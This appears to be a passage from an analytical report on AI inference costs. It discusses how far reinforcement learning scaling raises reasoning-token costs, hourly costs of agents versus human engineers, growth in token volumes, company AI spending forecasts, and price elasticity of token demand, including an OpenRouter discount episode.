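Among the seven models that set GPQA records, the yearly gain is 1.00 whether or not the equation includes cost. Seven models are too few to overturn the result from the larger sample, but the claim that about half of GPQA progress is associated with higher cost holds for good-value models and hasn't been shown for the best ones.

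### Does the extra cost last?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that coding and mathematics may depend less on cost because they gained more from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. They assume that RL doesn't directly raise the cost of inference. The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees, arguing in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL improves a model largely by teaching it to make good use of longer reasoning. When developers first turned language models into reasoning models, RL added about 1% to the cost of training, but the headline results took about 30 times as many tokens per use.

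Ord also estimates that RL would need 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. In a chart OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL added about half as many points, so RL would need twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain.

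Developers could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of training. But an xAI chart suggested that, by July 2025, Grok 4 had used as much computing for RL as for initial training. From that even split, using ten times as much computing for RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord's preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, concludes that most further gains from this approach will need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

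In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that harder tasks cost a lot per use at first because they take more steps. But he argues that the cost doesn't stay high, because the price of reaching any given ability falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year. A related analysis by Ord couldn't show this fall because it covered only models that were the best available when they came out.

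Denain also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis, Ord had few points for estimating the slope, and a better training method can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another.

One of Ord's own comparisons supports Denain's argument. On two benchmarks, GPT-5 reaches the same score as o3 with about a third of the tokens, so a user who needs only o3's ability can now get it with fewer.

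Mostly, though, Ord and Denain are answering different questions. Ord asks what the newest ability costs, while Denain asks what the same ability costs later. Suppose the best result costs 3× more each year, and each ability then gets 5× cheaper in a year. A company that always buys last year's best ability pays a fifteenth of what the leaders pay per task. Its cost per task still grows 3× a year because it keeps moving to a newer ability, whereas a company whose needs stay fixed sees its cost per task fall.

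Ord does not settle how long a new ability stays expensive, and Denain does not settle whether anyone can afford the next ability when it first becomes available, or whether a rate measured largely on benchmarks applies to long real-world jobs.

### Longer tasks and agents

Agents can cost more per task without becoming worse value if the tasks also get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord therefore uses hourly cost, which is the cost of a task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, divided by the hours a person would need to do it. If task length and cost per task both triple each year, agents stay as competitive with people as before.

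Ord read the costs of AI agents off a chart by the evaluation group METR. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. They cost far more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. He notes that the chart covers few models and that METR seems to have estimated OpenAI's costs from the price of o1, an expensive model. His hourly figures are also probably too high, because the chart shows the budget METR allowed for each task, and that budget has to cover tasks much longer than the one whose length he divides by.

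Agents also use more tokens than chatbots, 5 to 30 times as many per task by Gartner's estimate. If a model of fixed size gets ten times cheaper to run by 2030, a task that moves from a chatbot to an agent would cost between half and three times what the chatbot cost in 2025.

Gartner (2026) forecast in August that the inference cost of each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. If that rise is measured from 2026, and the cost per token falls 1.58× a year, each workflow would have to use more than 12 times as many tokens, or a smaller multiple with more expensive models. Total spending would rise faster still if companies also ran more workflows.

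### Token volumes and company bills

The number of tokens processed is still growing several-fold a year, though perhaps more slowly than before. Google was processing 1,300 trillion tokens a month in October 2025, more than 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to its *Q3 earnings call*. By May 2026 the figure was over 3,200 trillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, which implies growth of about 4.7× a year since October. CIO Dive reports a Gartner estimate of 300 trillion tokens a day worldwide in July 2026, growing 500% to 600% a year, or 6× to 7×.

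At that pace, total spending rises unless the average price paid per token falls by at least a factor of 6 each year. In 2025 it hardly fell. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenRouter's customers paid about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens throughout the year. They were buying better models for the same money, with the median token coming from a model that scored 0.30 on the Intelligence Index in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

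Average prices fell much faster in 2026. Among Vercel's customers, they fell between April and October at a rate equivalent to a 5.4-fold drop over a full year. That would almost offset the growth in tokens that Gartner estimates, but the figure comes from one company's customers over six months.

Revenue figures show that some AI bills rose steeply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to the data company YipitData, though some of that growth may be spending that moved from competitors. CIO Dive also cites a report by Mavvrik, which sells cost-management software, in which nearly half of organisations said they had reported surprises in AI spending to their boards.

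Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing an index from the company Silicon Data. Citadel Securities describes what appears to be the same index as a measure of the price and mix of tokens. If so, the doubling means that the average token became more expensive because customers chose costlier models, and the index doesn't measure total spending.

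Forecasters expect spending to keep growing, but more slowly. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on cloud infrastructure designed for AI would double to $42 billion in 2026 and reach $66 billion in 2027. Spending on inference would overtake spending on training in 2026, at $23.3 billion, and rise by two-thirds in 2027 to about $39 billion, or 59% of the total. These figures cover only rented infrastructure, not the chips that AI companies own.

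Gartner's broadest forecast of AI spending, which covers everything from data centres to AI-equipped phones, was $2.59 trillion for 2026 in its May version (Gartner, 2026). In the August version, annual growth falls from 49% in 2026 to 15% in 2030 (Software Strategies Blog, 2026), and the yearly rates together imply that spending in 2030 will be 3.3 times as high as in 2025. If spending on inference grew only that much while the cost per token fell tenfold, providers could process 33 times as many tokens, with the number doubling each year. Token use is currently growing far faster than that, so either its growth will slow sharply or inference will take a much larger share of AI spending.

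### When do cheaper tokens raise total spending?

Cheaper tokens raise total spending when demand grows more than in proportion to the fall in price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity e, total spending is proportional to

price^(1 − e)

so a lower price raises spending if e is above 1 and reduces it if e is below 1. An elasticity above 1 is also the condition for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. The table shows what a tenfold fall in price would do.

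| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.0× | 0.6× |
| 1 | 10× | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 12.9× | 1.3× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

Published estimates of the price elasticity of demand are close to 1, the level above which a price cut raises total spending. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and got elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on what they controlled for. But when one host cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other hosts. If every host cut prices together, use would rise by less, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. They conclude that cheaper tokens probably don't raise total spending in the short run, but leave the long run open because companies take time to find new uses.

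Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10 for individual groups of models, depending on the assumed size of the potential market, so that assumption alone can move the estimate from below 1 to above it.

A price promotion in the summer of 2026 shows how much demand for one model can differ from demand for all models. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a 19-day period, for most of which OpenAI's model Terra cost 60% less than at launch and its model Luna cost 90% less. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which OpenAI had launched on the same day as the other two and did not discount. At the discounted prices, spending rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level on Terra and 1.4 times on Luna.

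However, about three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies. A customer who switches to Luna from a more expensive model and does the same work spends less overall, even though spending on Luna rises. When the promotion ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their combined daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the promotion. Demand was evidently growing for reasons other than price, so the effect of the discount is hard to measure.

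Spending can also rise because models improve. An agent that can fix software bugs attracts customers who wouldn't have bought a weaker model at a tenth of the price. Spending can therefore rise even if the price elasticity of demand is below 1, so growth in spending alone doesn't show that cheaper tokens caused it.

Cheaper tokens are most likely to reduce a bill when both the amount of work and the ability it requires are fixed. A company that translates a set number of documents has little use for extra tokens or a stronger model. On OpenRouter in late 2025, people using models for translation paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens and used models that scored 0.32 on the Intelligence Index. Programmers, who can usually give a better model harder work, used models that scored 0.51.
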